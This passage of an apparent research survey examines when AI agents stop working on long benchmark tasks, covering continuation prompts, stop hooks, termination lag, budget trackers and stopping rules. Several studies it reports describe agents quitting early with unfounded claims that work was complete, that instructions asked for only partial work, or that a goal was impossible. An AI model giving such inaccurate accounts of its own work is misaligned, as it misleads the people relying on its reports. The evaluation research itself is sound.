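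In 2026 studies, the hard part of self-correction seems to be finding the mistake. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models could repair an error if told where it was, but could not locate it themselves. In contrast, Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that all three models tested did worse when given such hints. In the same study, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own math errors, while the much more accurate DeepSeek corrected only 16.7%. But DeepSeek made only about 30 errors in 500 problems, so 16.7% is about five corrections, too few to show that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves.

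None of these experiments tested agents on long tasks. An agent can run code and read the result, which a model revising an answer from memory cannot do. Still, the pattern Stav and colleagues found fits the console chip. Checking the work again is most useful when the task states a requirement the agent can easily test, and the agent working on the chip had no reference picture to test against.

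### When the gate knows the answer

The obvious remedy for unreliable self-checks is to let the real scorer decide when the run may end, as Inspect does when an evaluator allows several attempts. UK AISI gives the example of an agent with three attempts at a hacking challenge. The evaluator can also generate the reply to a wrong submission during the run, so the reply could include details of what went wrong.

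An agent gains more from hearing "wrong, try again" when fewer answers are plausible. If a question has four options, an agent that guesses is right 25% of the time with one attempt but 75% of the time with three, because it can rule out each rejected option. In the hacking challenge, the answer is a hidden string that the agent has almost no chance of guessing, so three attempts help it much less.

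The scorer also keeps correct answers from being revised, because the run ends as soon as the agent submits one. In Haiku's reasoning results, revising every answer changed the score from 35.0% to 34.5%. If a scorer had ended the run after each correct first answer and the model had revised the others exactly as before, the score would have been 35.0 + 12.75 = 47.75%. The model's corrections would have been no better, so the 13-point difference comes entirely from preventing it from revising correct answers. Stav and colleagues note that some earlier reports of successful self-correction depended on using the correct answers in this way.

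A gate can avoid much of this problem by testing only what the agent could have tested itself, such as whether a required file exists or whether the program passes tests that came with the task. The evaluator then keeps the hidden tests for the final score, as Inspect Evals does for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the agent has a single attempt and the tests run afterward. Li and colleagues also propose showing the agent checkable acceptance criteria wherever the task permits. That makes the task easier too, but every agent gets the same help at the start instead of more help after each mistake.

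If the evaluator wants to allow several attempts, the harness can save a copy of the work at the first submission. Scoring both that copy and the final version gives two success rates from the same runs, one before the agent received any verdict and one after.

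## What happens when a stopped agent is told to go on

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI gave agents 12 hours to replicate a machine-learning paper, and most of the models often quit early. The researchers then reran some models without the option to quit. These models are long out of date, but the experiment is still a useful early test of what an agent does with time it would otherwise have left unused.

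### Removing the option to stop

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) asked agents to rebuild the experiments of 20 papers from scratch. A judge model graded each attempt against a long list of requirements, and the score was the weighted share that the attempt met. The first agent, BasicAgent, was a modified version of Inspect's standard agent. It worked until it ran out of time or called the submit tool, which the researchers had presented as an "end task" tool to discourage agents from calling it too soon.

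Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still often stopped early. Some reported that they had finished, and others reported a problem they could not solve. They usually justified stopping by claiming that the instructions asked for only a partial replication.

For the second agent, IterativeAgent, the researchers removed the tool for ending a run, so each run lasted the full 12 hours. They also told the model at every call to take only the next step, and they sent a fixed user message whenever a reply contained no tool call.

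| Model | BasicAgent score (%) | IterativeAgent score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |

The two models that tended to stop early scored higher, and o1's average rose on all 20 papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had left little time unused, lost about five points, so o1 overtook it.

It is hard to say how much of this came from preventing the agent from ending early, because IterativeAgent also had new prompts, which Starace and colleagues suspect suited OpenAI's models better. They think Sonnet might have outscored o1 again if they had changed BasicAgent only to prevent it from ending early, but they did not test this.

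With the extra time, o1 wrote much more of the necessary code but did not get more experiments working. Its score for writing the code rose from 19.5% to 43.3%, while its score for getting the experiments to run went from 5.7% to 4.5%, a change within the margin of error. Its score for matching the paper's results was zero with both agents. When the researchers extended o1's run to 36 hours, its overall score reached only 26.0%, and on the papers where they graded hourly copies of the work, most of the progress came in the first hour. A 12-hour run cost about $400 per paper.

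### Prompted runs as a separate arm

Evaluators can report the two kinds of run separately, as *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) does in a security benchmark built on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A program checks which of 16 capabilities an agent has demonstrated. The capabilities fall into five levels, from reaching the faulty code to full control. Each model had three runs of up to 300 turns per flaw and got credit for anything it achieved in any of them.

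In the primary arm, the harness sent the agent no messages during the run. In the coaching arm, it sent three kinds:

- If the agent stopped calling tools with budget left, a message asked it to continue.
- If the agent went 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, a message asked it to submit what it had.
- When 75% of the turns were gone, a message gave the number remaining and asked the agent to concentrate on the best result still within reach.

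A third arm, run only with GPT-5.5, replaced the harness with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Lee and Brumley use the primary arm for their headline results because some models follow coaching and others ignore it. A score that included coaching would partly measure how well a model follows instructions.

The table gives the number of flaws on which each model reached the third level, which separated the models best.

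| Model | Primary arm | Coaching arm | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | $51 → $67 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 | $5 → $7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 | $204 → $299 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 | $30 → $46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | 3 | $6 → $7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 | $35 → $53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 | $28 → $20 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.7 did not reach the third level in either arm. Only Mythos Preview gained full control in these two arms, on 18 flaws without coaching and 16 with it.

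Gemini did worse with coaching, but the continuation prompt is unlikely to be the cause. The harness sends it only when the run would otherwise have ended, and an agent keeps credit for every capability it has demonstrated, so the prompt can raise a run's score but not lower it. The other two messages could lower the score because they interrupt agents that are still working. Gemini's coached runs also had about three times as many failures of the connection to the model, and these ended runs early. This would help explain why Gemini did worse even at the first level, which it reached on 40 flaws without coaching and 29 with it.

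GPT-5.5's gain is also hard to attribute to the continuation prompt, because a different harness can evidently produce much the same improvement. With Codex, the model reached the third level on 20 flaws, almost as many as in the coaching arm, without any of the three messages and at about $10 per run.

### Gains after the first stop

In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) more carefully isolated the effect of continuing. They ran two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on the same 41 tasks with a much larger budget of 2,000 turns. Under native stopping, a reply without a tool call ended the run. In the continued runs, the harness answered each such reply with a fixed message that said the agent had budget left and asked it to refine its approach and submit again. The researchers left out the number of remaining turns so that it would not influence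 the agent.

| | DeepSeek | MiMo |
|---|---|---|
| Native runs that ended with a stop response | 96.7% | 92.7% |
| Mean capabilities with native stopping (of 16) | 3.07 | 3.02 |
| Mean capabilities with continuation (of 16) | 4.90 | 5.39 |
| Difference | 1.83 | 2.37 |
| Mean gain after the first stop, within continued runs | 1.56 | 1.90 |
| Continued runs that gained anything after the first stop | 45.7% | 53.7% |

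The difference between continued and native runs has more than one possible cause. When a continued run's conversation reached 850,000 tokens, the harness had the model summarize it and start again from the summary, help that native runs did not get.

Measuring gains within continued runs avoids most of this problem, because it includes only what an agent achieved after native stopping would have ended its run. These gains are about 80–85% as large as the difference between the arms. Summaries could rarely have affected a run before its first stop, since only one of the 246 native runs ended because the conversation had grown too long.

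After the first stop, the prompts and summaries were used together, so the within-run figures cannot separate their effects. Limited evidence comes from another version of the harness, which erased the conversation instead of summarizing it and kept only the code that had already earned credit. DeepSeek averaged 4.59 capabilities with this version, so most of the benefit did not depend on the summaries.

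The averages also hide the fact that more than half of DeepSeek's continued runs gained nothing after the first stop. The prompt worked better on tasks closer to the model's abilities. On the 21 tasks that Mythos Preview had solved completely, DeepSeek gained an average of 2.25 capabilities after its first stop, compared with 0.80 on the other 20.

These results weaken one of Lee and Brumley's arguments about their own benchmark, which is that most failed runs used fewer than the 300 turns allowed, so the models must have been limited by their reasoning rather than their turn budget. An agent that stops on its own leaves turns unused even when more work would have helped, which was often the case for the two models that Kang and colleagues tested.

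### Why the gains fade

DeepSeek's continued runs gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Over the same period, the share of turns on which the agent stopped again rose from 1.0% to 41.9%. By then, many turns consisted of the agent declining to work and the harness sending the same message again.

Kang and colleagues define a stop burst as at least 4 stops in the agent's last 20 replies. They examined the stretch from the first burst in a conversation to the next summary or the end of the run. DeepSeek gained nothing in 96.1% of these stretches, and MiMo in 99.6%. In one run, the agent eventually repeated the same sentences over and over.

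Part of the problem may be that an agent's pessimistic conclusions carry over from one conversation to the next. In 82.9% of DeepSeek's runs and 49.4% of MiMo's, at least one summary contained a claim that some capability was impossible to achieve. After restarting from a summary with such a claim, DeepSeek stopped again after an average of 66 turns, compared with 116 after restarting from a summary without one.

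Agents that judged a capability impossible were also less likely to achieve it. DeepSeek succeeded in 10.6% of cases where it had made such a judgment and 21.8% of cases where it had not. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts only successes after the judgment in the first group, but successes at any time in the second. Agents may also have made these judgments more often in runs that were going badly. Still, DeepSeek later achieved a capability it had called impossible in 43 cases, and MiMo did so in 18, so an agent's statement that it can go no further is not reliable.

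The researchers then built a method called SCoRe, which responds to a stop burst by summarizing the conversation and restarting the agent. It also tells the model to record any conclusion that a task is impossible as unproven. They compared SCoRe with the other methods on the 21 easier tasks. The costs are for DeepSeek, whose tokens are unusually cheap.

| Method | Mean capabilities (of 16) | Mean cost per run |
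|---|---|---|
| Native stopping | 3.51 | $0.21 |
| Continuation with ordinary summaries | 5.95 | $3.36 |
| SCoRe | 6.65 | $2.82 |

Ordinary continuation raised the score by about 70% and increased the cost sixteenfold. The native runs cost about 6 cents per capability, while each additional capability gained by continuing cost about $1.30. SCoRe reduced the cost of each additional capability to about 83 cents, partly because shorter conversations are cheaper to process.

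Restarting at the right time seems to have mattered more than rewording the verdicts. With the restarts alone, DeepSeek averaged 6.14 capabilities. With the rewording alone, it averaged 5.32, lower than with ordinary summaries. The differences are small for 21 tasks, but they offer little evidence that a more encouraging summary is enough by itself.

### Benchmarks that refuse early stops

Some newer benchmarks do not let the agent end the run. In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 25 tasks in which they had to speed up or otherwise improve the software that trains and runs AI models. Each run lasted 12 or 24 hours. Whenever the agent tried to finish early, the harness ran a stop hook, a small program that prompted it to continue.

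The researchers describe three runs in which the agent had declared its work complete:

| Model | Score when it declared completion | Score after continuing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 365.43 | 456.03 | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 40.81 | 46.53 | 14.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 219.28 | 235.19 | 7.3% |

Each task has its own scale, so only the percentages are comparable. The agents changed their code after declaring completion and then scored higher on hidden tests, so the gains are real. But Hu and colleagues selected these three runs from 150 and do not report how often the stop hook fired or how often it led to no improvement. The examples show that current models can stop too early, but they do not establish the average gain from a prompt.

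The figures for all 150 runs are more representative, although they include agents that never tried to stop. In 135 runs, the agent improved its best score in the second half of its time. Most of these improvements were small, with a median of about 3% among runs that already had a positive score at halfway, but 33 runs improved by more than 10%. A long period without progress was not a reliable sign that the agent would not improve again. In 51 runs, the agent set a new best score after using at least a quarter of its budget without improving.

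*EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark of 134 long tasks, also refuses early exits. Its agents worked for 12 hours, and the harness recorded the best score so far. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. It gained 6.7 points in the third and fourth hours, but only 0.4 in the last two. Averaged over all tasks, the scores of all five models closely followed the curve

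S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

Here t is the time worked, S_max is the score that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time when it reaches half that score, and β determines how steeply it rises. Eventually, each doubling of time adds less to the score than the one before.

The curve is an average over many tasks, and single runs are much less smooth. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis of a gravitational-wave signal. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point, but together those 27 raised it from 42.8 to 67.0. An agent on such a task may have to fail many times between improvements, and it could easily take those failures as a reason to stop.

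Every agent in the main experiment had to continue, so these curves do not show how much of the progress came after an agent tried to stop. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) offers more direct evidence, reporting that runs that kept working gained 4.8 and 7.2 points more than matched runs that had stopped.

All of these benchmarks score an agent by its best result. An agent that later ruins its solution keeps its earlier score, so continuing costs money but cannot lower the score. Many other evaluations, including most of those for software repair, grade only the final state of the work.

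### When the work was already correct

Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured what agents do after they have solved a software repair. They saved the state of the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's official tests on each version. The agents never saw the results. If an agent's code first passes at step F and the run ends at step S, then

termination lag = S − F,

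and the share of the run that came after the solution is (S − F) / S. For example, an agent that fixes the fault at step 30 and stops at step 48 has a lag of 18 steps, or 37.5% of its run.

In the table, the median lag covers runs that ended successfully, while the last three columns cover every run that reached a correct version at some point.

| Model and benchmark | Median lag in steps (share of run) | Stayed correct | Broke, then repaired | Ended broken |
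|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | 16 (35%) | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Multilingual | 18 (37%) | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Verified | 57 (60%) | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Multilingual | 56 (54%) | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | 6 (36%) | 88% | 8% | 4% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 had a median lag of 10 steps, or 54% of its run. These agents kept working, without a prompt, on code that already passed, the opposite problem from agents that quit after a few minutes.

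The extra steps may have been useful, because an agent cannot see the official tests and has to check for itself whether its fix works. After the first correct version, agents used about half to two-thirds of their steps to run tests and other checks, and most of the rest to read code. Further edits to the program made up only 2–6% of these steps for the models in the table.

Because of those few edits, between 1% and 8% of the runs that reached a correct version still ended with a broken one. The 8% was for Laguna-XS.2 on the multilingual benchmark. The model solved 48% of the tasks there, and would have solved about 52% if every run had stopped at its first correct version. In almost a third of Laguna's multilingual runs that reached a correct version, the agent broke the code and then fixed it. Any of these runs would have counted as a failure if it had run out of budget before the fix.

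Cim and colleagues did not test continuation prompts, so nobody knows whether a prompt would make these figures better or worse. But an agent that is told to continue after it has run its checks and stopped has few obvious options other than changing something.

Small models can have particular trouble recognizing that they have finished. In *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a 30-billion-parameter model ran a 16-step genetics analysis. In six of 169 step executions, it used up its allowance of 200 tool calls even though the step's output files were already complete. The harness therefore sends the reverse of a continuation prompt, a message telling the agent to stop and write its summary, when the agent repeats an identical tool call. This ended the repetition in 12 of 14 cases, but four of those 12 steps still failed.

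### When a continuation prompt helps and when it harms

For an evaluation that grades the final state, a simple calculation shows what the effect depends on. Let p be the share of stops at which the work is unfinished, g the chance that a prompt leads the agent to finish it, and b the chance that a prompt leads the agent to spoil work that was already complete. If the harness prompts at every stop, the success rate changes by

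p × g − (1 − p) × b.

Suppose a prompt turns 10% of unfinished runs into successes and 5% of finished ones into failures. On a hard benchmark where 90% of stops are premature, the success rate rises by 0.09 − 0.005, or 8.5 percentage points. On an easier one where only 20% are premature, it falls by 2 points. The same prompt could therefore raise a weak model's score and lower a strong one's on the same tasks, because the strong model has usually finished when it stops. If the benchmark keeps the best result from each run, the prompt cannot turn a success into a failure, so it cannot lower the score.

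A continuation prompt probably has the best chance of rescuing a run when the agent stopped for a reason that had little to do with the task. The research agent that completed one of six stages and waited for an instruction needed only another turn, and o1 may have needed little more. The chance is much lower when the agent lacks something the prompt does not provide. In PushBench, where agents had to collect a set number of items, blocking early finishes mostly led agents to run out of budget instead of stopping early.

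An agent may also be able to do the task and still not respond to the prompt. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, found a case of this in a model that answered math problems in a single reply. Sheikh trained the model about eight times on the same few hundred worked solutions, then briefly on unrelated everyday instructions. Its accuracy fell from 95.4% to 59.3%, while a similar model that had seen each of its training solutions only once lost no accuracy. The damaged model often stopped after a few lines.

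Sheikh then added the word "Wait" whenever a reply ended early or lacked a final answer, which recovered 41% of the accuracy the damaged model had lost relative to the other one. A harsher second round of training, on puzzles with bare answers, had cut accuracy to 22.5%, and adding "Wait" after that round recovered only 6.5% of the loss. Preventing that model from ending its turn recovered nothing, because it wrote one final answer after another until it ran out of space.

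But after either kind of damage, five small training updates on worked solutions restored nearly all of the accuracy. That is too little training to teach a model mathematics, so the model must still have had the ability. An agent working with tools may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to treat failure after a continuation prompt as proof that the model could not do the task.

Continuation prompts also become less likely to rescue an agent as a run goes on. Some agents have merely paused when they receive the first prompt, but most of those that receive a tenth have stopped repeatedly and achieved nothing since. In the security tasks, several stops close together were a better sign than any single stop that more prompts wouldn't help, and starting afresh from a summary worked better than sending the same message again.

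The risk of spoiling finished work is easier to control. A harness can save the work at each stop, and its prompt can allow the agent to say it has finished. Neither precaution helps when the agent was right to stop, as in the office tasks of Unfinished-Bench, which an agent could complete only by breaking a rule.

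## Deciding when more work is worth its cost

Continuing DeepSeek's runs on the security tasks multiplied their cost by sixteen. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much the evaluator values an additional capability. The same question comes up at every step of a run. In principle, the run should continue while the expected gain from the next step exceeds that step's cost.

Let p be the chance that the next step produces a new best score, J the expected size of that improvement, and c the cost of the step in points of score. If the benchmark keeps the best result, another step is worthwhile when

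p × J > c.

To set c, an evaluator has to decide what a point is worth. If half an hour of agent time costs $20 and the evaluator would pay $20 for one more point, then c is 1 for each half-hour step. Here are two invented runs of the same task:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Last improvement | 10 minutes ago | 3 hours ago |
| Best score so far | 92 | 60 |
| Score that good runs reach | 95 | 95 |
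| Chance of a new best in the next half hour | 30% | 10% |
| Expected size of the improvement | 2 points | 20 points |
| Expected gain | 0.6 points | 2 points |

Headroom is the distance between a run's best score and a reference level for the task. The harness should stop run A, which has just improved but has only 3 points of headroom, and continue run B, which has stalled for three hours but has 35. A patience rule, which stops a run after a set period without improvement, would do the opposite.

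A run that fails the condition may still be worth continuing, because a new best might be followed by others. *Long-Horizon Scaling* proves that stopping is right if the run would fail the condition even immediately after an improvement, when another is most likely. Run A is roughly in that position. The proof assumes that improvements never become more likely as time passes, and that expected improvements never shrink as headroom grows.

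### Agents stop after handing in work

In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, a team from the Chinese company Meituan and several universities examined how real runs end, using two benchmarks that score intermediate versions of the work. AutoLab, which Xu, Huang and colleagues describe in *AutoLab* (2026), has 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or training a small model, with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks and a 20-hour budget. One example, from Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, is rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language.

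The team analyzed 665 AutoLab runs by seven models and 1,517 FrontierSWE runs by nine. On AutoLab, the agent itself ended 66% of the runs, typically after about a third of the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the 20-hour cap. The public records don't show why they ended, but nearly all of these runs had submitted work shortly beforehand.

Agents tended to stop right after submitting, whether or not the submission was an improvement. The last submission before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the other submissions in the same runs. Once the team accounted for the timing of submissions, an agent's current score did not predict whether it would stop.

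In about 87% of the final messages on AutoLab, the agent claimed that the work was complete, and in 26% it claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. These stronger claims were somewhat informative, since 24% of the runs with them were overtaken by another run of the same model on the same task, compared with 46% of the runs with other completion claims.

In about 11% of the stops, the agent hadn't really decided to stop working. It announced its next step and ended its turn, wrote a tool call as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. Other runs of the same model overtook 66% of these stopped runs.

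### Dry spells and headroom

The analysis compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same elapsed time to separate the effects of stalling and headroom. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement multiplied the odds of a new best in the next step by 0.74 on FrontierSWE and by 0.92 on AutoLab, where the effect is weak and may be due to chance. The longer a run goes without improving, the less likely it is to improve soon, but the length of the stall had no detectable effect on the size of the improvement.

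Headroom did affect the size of the next improvement. When a run was 10 points behind the others, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger than theirs on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. Over the next tenth of the budget, it gained 2.4 points more than the others on AutoLab and 3.0 points more on FrontierSWE.

A run's current score can matter a lot when deciding whether to continue it. For example, two runs by the model GLM had each used 35% of their budget and had gone about 10% of the budget without improving. The run with 65 points gained another 22.7 before it ended, while the run with 91 points gained 1.0.

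This is partly arithmetic, since a run with 91 points out of 100 cannot gain 22.7. But the pattern also held when the team left out runs that had scored almost nothing or were already above the level most other models reached. In this middle range, a run 10 points ahead of another gained about 1.5 points less over the next tenth of the budget on AutoLab and 1.4 less on FrontierSWE.

The expected improvement also depends on how the benchmark converts results into points. For tasks about speed, Xu and colleagues calculate a score between 0 and 1 as

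s = ½ × log(m_B / m) / log(m_B / m_R),

where m is the agent's running time, m_B the starting program's and m_R that of a human reference solution. In one task, the starting program took 750 milliseconds and the reference took 100. Claude Opus 4.6 got it down to 18, which gives a score of about 0.93. Every halving of the time adds about 0.17, so going from 36 to 18 milliseconds earns as much as going from 750 to 375. An evaluator who cared about the milliseconds themselves would stop much sooner.

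### Patience, restarts and headroom rules

A fixed budget is the simplest stopping rule, but its size is hard to choose. An evaluator can split the budget among several independent runs and keep the best result. On AutoLab, the better of two half-length runs scored 2.5 points higher than one full run, but on FrontierSWE it scored 7.3 points lower.

Patience rules are meant to adapt to each run. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested one on a pair of agents, where one writes an answer and the other criticizes it for up to six rounds. The rule ended the loop after two revisions in a row had barely changed the meaning. On 60 questions, it used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. However, a fixed limit of three rounds did better, using 53% fewer tokens with about the same quality, and returning the first draft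 used 86% fewer. These questions had short answers, so revision may not have improved them much.

Always returning the highest-scoring draft would have raised the average score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shrivastava takes this as a sign that finding the best round is the harder problem. The true gain is probably smaller, because the judge's scores were noisy and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

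The Meituan team tested its rules by replaying them on the recorded runs. To simulate ending a run early, they used its best score up to that point. To simulate a restart, they switched to another recorded run of the same model on the same task. The table gives the change in score, out of 100.

| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a fresh run whenever the agent quits, keep the best result | One run with the same declared budget | +4.4 | +3.5 |
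| Same, but return the final state of the last attempt | One run with the same declared budget | −7.7 | −8.6 |
| Also restart after 20% of the budget without improvement | Restarting only when the agent quits | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Stop when the expected gain, estimated from headroom, is too small | Best simpler rule at the same agent time | +5.9 | +5.4 |
| Same, but estimated from the length of the dry spell | Best simpler rule at the same agent time | +2.6 | +1.2 |

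Restarting after a quit helped mainly because it used the time the agent had left, which averaged between a fifth and a quarter of a task's budget. Compared with two shorter runs with the same total agent time, restarting had an advantage on AutoLab too small to distinguish from zero, though on FrontierSWE the advantage was 9.6 points.

Restarting a stalled run did much worse than continuing it because restarting threw away the work the agent had already done. On AutoLab, continuing beat restarting by 6.2 points, even after 30% of the budget had passed without improvement.

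The headroom rule checks the run after every 2.5% of the budget. Its reference level is the 75th percentile of other models' final scores on the task. The rule looks up how much other models' runs gained from a similar position over the next 10% of the budget, and stops the run if the gain per unit of time is below a set threshold. If the agent quits first, the rule starts a fresh run with the remaining budget. The last two rows of the table compare scores when runs use half the task budget on average.

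This rule is useful for someone who wants good results at a low cost, but it would be awkward in a ranking of models because a model's score would depend partly on which other models had already attempted the task. The rule would also tend to stop an unusually strong model soon after it passed the reference level, even if it could have gone much further. When the team instead used the maximum possible score as the reference and used other tasks to estimate the gains, the advantage fell to 2.4 points on AutoLab and to 0.6 on FrontierSWE, where it was indistinguishable from zero.

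The rules also differ in which models they help. On AutoLab, headroom-based stopping gained 14.2 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which tended to keep working after it stopped making progress, but at most 1.7 points for the three models that used the least of their budgets. Restarting after the model quit gained 13.4 points for GPT-5.5, one of those three.

### Telling the agent its budget

An evaluator could instead tell the agent how much budget remains and let it decide whether to keep working. The tracker in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) shows the agent, at every round, how much of each tool's budget it has used and how much is left. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes a prompt that has the agent state, before each step, how many tokens that step will use.

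*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such information leads agents to stop for good reasons. The agents answered questions with a search tool and could each take up to eight actions. In some runs the tool was broken and returned only paragraphs about unrelated topics. The agents recognized these results as useless at least 97% of the time, but usually kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions, but answered only one of those questions at that point. When the researchers made it answer then, it got 114 right.

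In another condition, the researchers stated the limit of eight actions, showed a countdown and warned that an unanswered question counted as wrong. The table shows success rates averaged over six settings, in which the tool worked throughout, failed throughout or failed for part of the run.

| Model | Limit not stated | Limit stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.9% | 31.2% |
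| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.7% | 58.1% |

Stating the budget helped, mostly by getting agents to answer before they ran out of actions. But the three smaller models still kept searching when it was pointless. When the tool was broken, they gave 51–79% of their answers on the last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit to sixteen, these models moved their answers to the sixteenth action and made roughly twice as many searches, without answering more questions correctly. The larger Qwen3-32B usually answered before the deadline, but it too made 46% more tool calls for no gain.

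Writing a stopping rule into the prompt only partly worked. When the harness enforced the rule, allowing only an answer after five useless results in a row, all four open models succeeded more often than with the original prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. The stopping point also stayed the same when the budget doubled.

This is a patience rule, and it worked, unlike the dry-spell restarts on AutoLab and FrontierSWE. The condition p × J > c may explain why. In this experiment, a tool that had failed from the start either recovered within three results or never did, so after five useless results another search had almost no chance of helping. The harness also let the agent answer with what it already knew, whereas a restart discards the agent's work. Zhang and colleagues note that the threshold of five would need adjusting for real tools, which may take longer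 to recover.

These results come mostly from small models and short tasks, but more capable agents don't necessarily manage a budget well either. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict at each step how much more budget they would need and to raise an alert if they were unlikely to finish. The agents' budget awareness correlated with their general strength at only about 0.35.

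### Why a shortened record is not a rerun

Replaying a rule doesn't require running the agents again, but it assumes that they would have behaved the same way under the new rule. Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) warn against this assumption in *EmailBench*, a benchmark of 206 office tasks with a limit of 15 iterations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 69 tasks and had finished 62 of them by the fifth iteration. o3 passed 46 and had finished 30 of them by then.

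Singh and colleagues caution that a lower limit could change what the agents do and how they answer, so with a limit of five, Sonnet might not pass 62 tasks and o3 might not pass 30. An agent with five iterations might skip a check and make a mistake, or it might start the work sooner and finish a task that previously took it eight. The recorded runs don't show which is more common.

The Meituan team argues that this matters less in its own data because only 10% of AutoLab runs checked the time. That is reasonable for agents that mostly ignore the clock, but it would not hold in a harness that displays a countdown, since the small models in the search experiment timed their answers to whatever deadline they were shown.

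The team's replays have other limits:

- They draw on at most three recorded runs of each model on each task. When restarting after quits, the replay ran out of runs with budget left in 18% of cases on AutoLab and 31% on FrontierSWE, so the real gains could be larger.
- They don't count the time needed to set up a fresh run or score the work.
- Only 724 of the 1,517 FrontierSWE runs had complete grades, and for one DeepSeek model just 11 of 167 did. Most of the FrontierSWE results use only these runs. Using all of them reduced the gain from restarting after quits from 3.5 to 3.1 points.

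Replay also cannot show whether it is better to restart an agent that quits or to tell it to continue, because neither benchmark recorded agents continuing after a stop. The team found that similar runs that continued later improved, but the agents in those runs had not decided to stop. An agent that thinks it has finished may use the extra time less well.

### Predicting the result before the run ends

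Evaluators can also save money by stopping a run once its result seems clear. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *EarlyEval* that a single pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 with three frontier models in mid-2026. They trained two classifiers on past runs by other agents, one to predict success and one to predict failure, using signs such as repeated actions, error messages and the timing of edits and tests. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, the harness stops the run and records the predicted result.

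In the ranking tests, Shi and colleagues used both classifiers on SWE-bench Verified but only the failure classifier on the other two benchmarks, where predictions of success were unreliable. They tested each agent with classifiers that were not trained on its runs. For TerminalBench, the table shows results from classifiers whose training data also excluded all other runs by the same model.

| Benchmark | Steps saved | Average change in score (points) | Agents that kept their exact rank |
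|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.0% | +0.8 | 81% |
| TerminalBench | 24.6% | −2.0 | 59% |
| Toolathlon | 23.0% | −0.9 | 70% |

The direction of the error follows from how the method works. Let S be the share of all runs that the harness stops as successes and F the share it stops as failures, and let a and b be the shares of those predictions that are correct. Then

change in score = S × (1 − a) − F × (1 − b).

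On SWE-bench Verified, the harness stopped 20.4% of runs as successes, and 93.9% of those predictions were correct. It stopped another 14.4% as failures, and 96.7% of those were correct. By the formula, the false successes add 1.24 points to the score and the false failures subtract 0.48, so the score is about 0.8 points too high. If a harness predicts only failures, its mistakes can only lower the score, because each one is a run that would have succeeded.

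An average error of two points can hide larger ones. On TerminalBench, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 points in the OpenHands harness but only 1.2 in Claude Code. These errors would have shifted the measured gap between the two harnesses by 3.4 points, for reasons unrelated to how well they worked.

Agents that recover late are probably at particular risk, because for much of the run they look likely to fail. Changing the continuation prompt could cause similar errors if the classifiers had learned from runs with the old prompt. Shi and colleagues recommend their method for comparing versions during development, and full runs for published scores.

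Lin and colleagues report that stopping runs early based on an agent's own budget forecasts saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs. To decide whether this saving is worthwhile, an evaluator also needs to know how many successful runs the same forecasts would have stopped.

### Persistence and productivity

When agents can end their own runs, a graph of average score against time combines two things. Let W(t) be the share of runs still working at time t, and r(t) the average rate at which those runs are improving. A stopped run no longer improves, so the average score of all runs rises at the rate

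W(t) × r(t).

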